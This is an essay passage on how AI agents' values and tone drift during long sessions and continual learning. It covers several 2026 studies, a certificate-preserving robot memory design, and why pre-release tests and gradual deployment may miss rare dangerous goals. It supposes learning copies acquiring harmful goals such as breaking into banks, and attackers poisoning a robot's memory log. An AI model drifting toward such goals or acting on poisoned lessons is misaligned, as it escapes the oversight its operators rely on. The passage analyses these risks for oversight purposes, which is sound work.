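The available measurements cover conversations and working sessions, not years. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly for programming. They took snapshots at various points, gave a model the session so far as context, and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the answer so that the exchange could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

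Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a typical AI assistant. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after filler. For example, a model that said it had no preferences after filler might say after real work that it preferred Python.

The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar shift, so the cause was not lessons the model absorbed from that job. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role usually reversed the change. Ding and colleagues measured tone, not goals, and their main result is based on five questions about the model as a programmer. A wider set of 25 questions produced smaller shifts in 22 of the 23 models.

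Other tests measure values more directly. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers instructed models at the start of a 100-turn conversation to be either strongly benevolent or strongly unkind. In both cases the models gradually drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster when they had been told to be unkind. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models given no instructions about values expressed them strongly in the first turn, then more mildly and more in line with the user's position.

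Drift can also look small in individuals and large in a group. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from an international survey and had them talk to each other repeatedly. By a strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of them changed their values when simulated by GPT-4o, and 6.4 per cent when simulated by a small Gemma model. Yet the mix of values in the simulated society still became distorted. The measure compared each simulated person's first two conversations with their whole history, so it could miss those who never held their assigned values. An owner who checked copies only against their own earlier behaviour could likewise miss copies that had the wrong goals from the start.

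All these changes took place in the model's context, so a new session would remove them. Training can make a change permanent, and nobody has tracked the values of a deployed model that kept learning from its work for even one subjective year.

### A certificate that does not change

Some engineers have tried to let an agent learn without changing what its operator has approved. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, designed a memory for robots that work under safety certificates. Each robot has a manifest, a file with seven entries on things like its registered capabilities. The certificate applies to a hash of the manifest, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry.

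The robot keeps a log of what it does. A fixed rule periodically turns the log into facts, which the robot's planning program can read but not edit. If the robot dropped glass cups when it gripped them with 15 newtons of force but held them with 25, the rule records 25 newtons as the recommended force, along with a confidence level and a link to the supporting events. The hash covers the manifest but not the facts, so the robot can store any number of facts without affecting its certificate. Qin and colleagues prove this, though it follows almost directly from the design.

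They tested the system on invented data. A simulated robot could grip glass cups 80 per cent of the time and unknown objects 20 per cent of the time. Without memory, it attempted all 1,000 grips in a run and failed about 498 times. With stored facts, it attempted about 544 and failed about 110 times. It also made fewer successful grips, about 435 instead of 503, because it had stopped trying to pick up unknown objects.

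"Identity" here means the approved configuration, so the hash would stay the same even if the stored facts led the robot to behave recklessly. According to the paper, behaviour can drift over many years of accumulated facts, and operators should monitor it. An attacker who could write to the log could also plant false lessons. The design does not cover sharing facts between robots, which a clan would need. Its advantage over learning in the weights is that an inspector can trace a stored fact back to the events behind it.

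### Testing a mind that keeps learning

Developers test a model before they release it. If most of its ability comes from what it learns afterwards, those tests can't show what it will later be able to do or want to do. For example, a copy that works on payment systems might discover in its eighth year how to break into banks, and its goals might have changed enough by then that it would want to.

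Rare changes are especially hard to catch in advance. If a copy has one chance in 10,000 of developing a dangerous goal in any subjective year, testers who watch one copy for ten subjective years have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. The company's 1,000 programmers work a combined 10,000 subjective years each calendar year, so on average one of them will develop such a goal in that time.

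Repeated testing would help, but the copies run so fast that they would need testing often. To test every programmer once per subjective year, the company would need 10,000 tests a year. If it merged them into one model before each round of testing, it would need only ten, but an undetected flaw in the merged model would reach every copy at once.

Sutskever thinks gradual deployment is part of the answer. In the interview with Patel, he said he now puts more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because even people who work on it find future systems hard to imagine. He thinks they would learn more from seeing a powerful AI at work than from reading an essay about one. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. He said that even if his company went straight for superintelligence,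 it would release the result gradually.

Patel supported this with examples from engineering. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and fixed them.

But an aeroplane does not gain new abilities in service, so when engineers fix a fault, they can expect the fix to hold for every aircraft of that type. Copies that learn on the job keep changing, so a year of safe operation is evidence about earlier, less capable versions of them. Patel himself called the prospect of merging what they learn "very precarious", because the combined mind might quickly become extremely powerful. Economic pressure to use such workers could also make deployment hard to reverse. Sutskever described market competition as a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He would like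 some cap on the power of the strongest systems but said he was not sure how to achieve it.

Gradual deployment is safest when people can find and correct problems faster than the copies learn. An owner could try to achieve this by running most copies with fixed weights, letting a few learn under close supervision, and testing the result before the others receive it. But most copies would then receive new lessons later, and a competitor that skipped the tests would learn faster.
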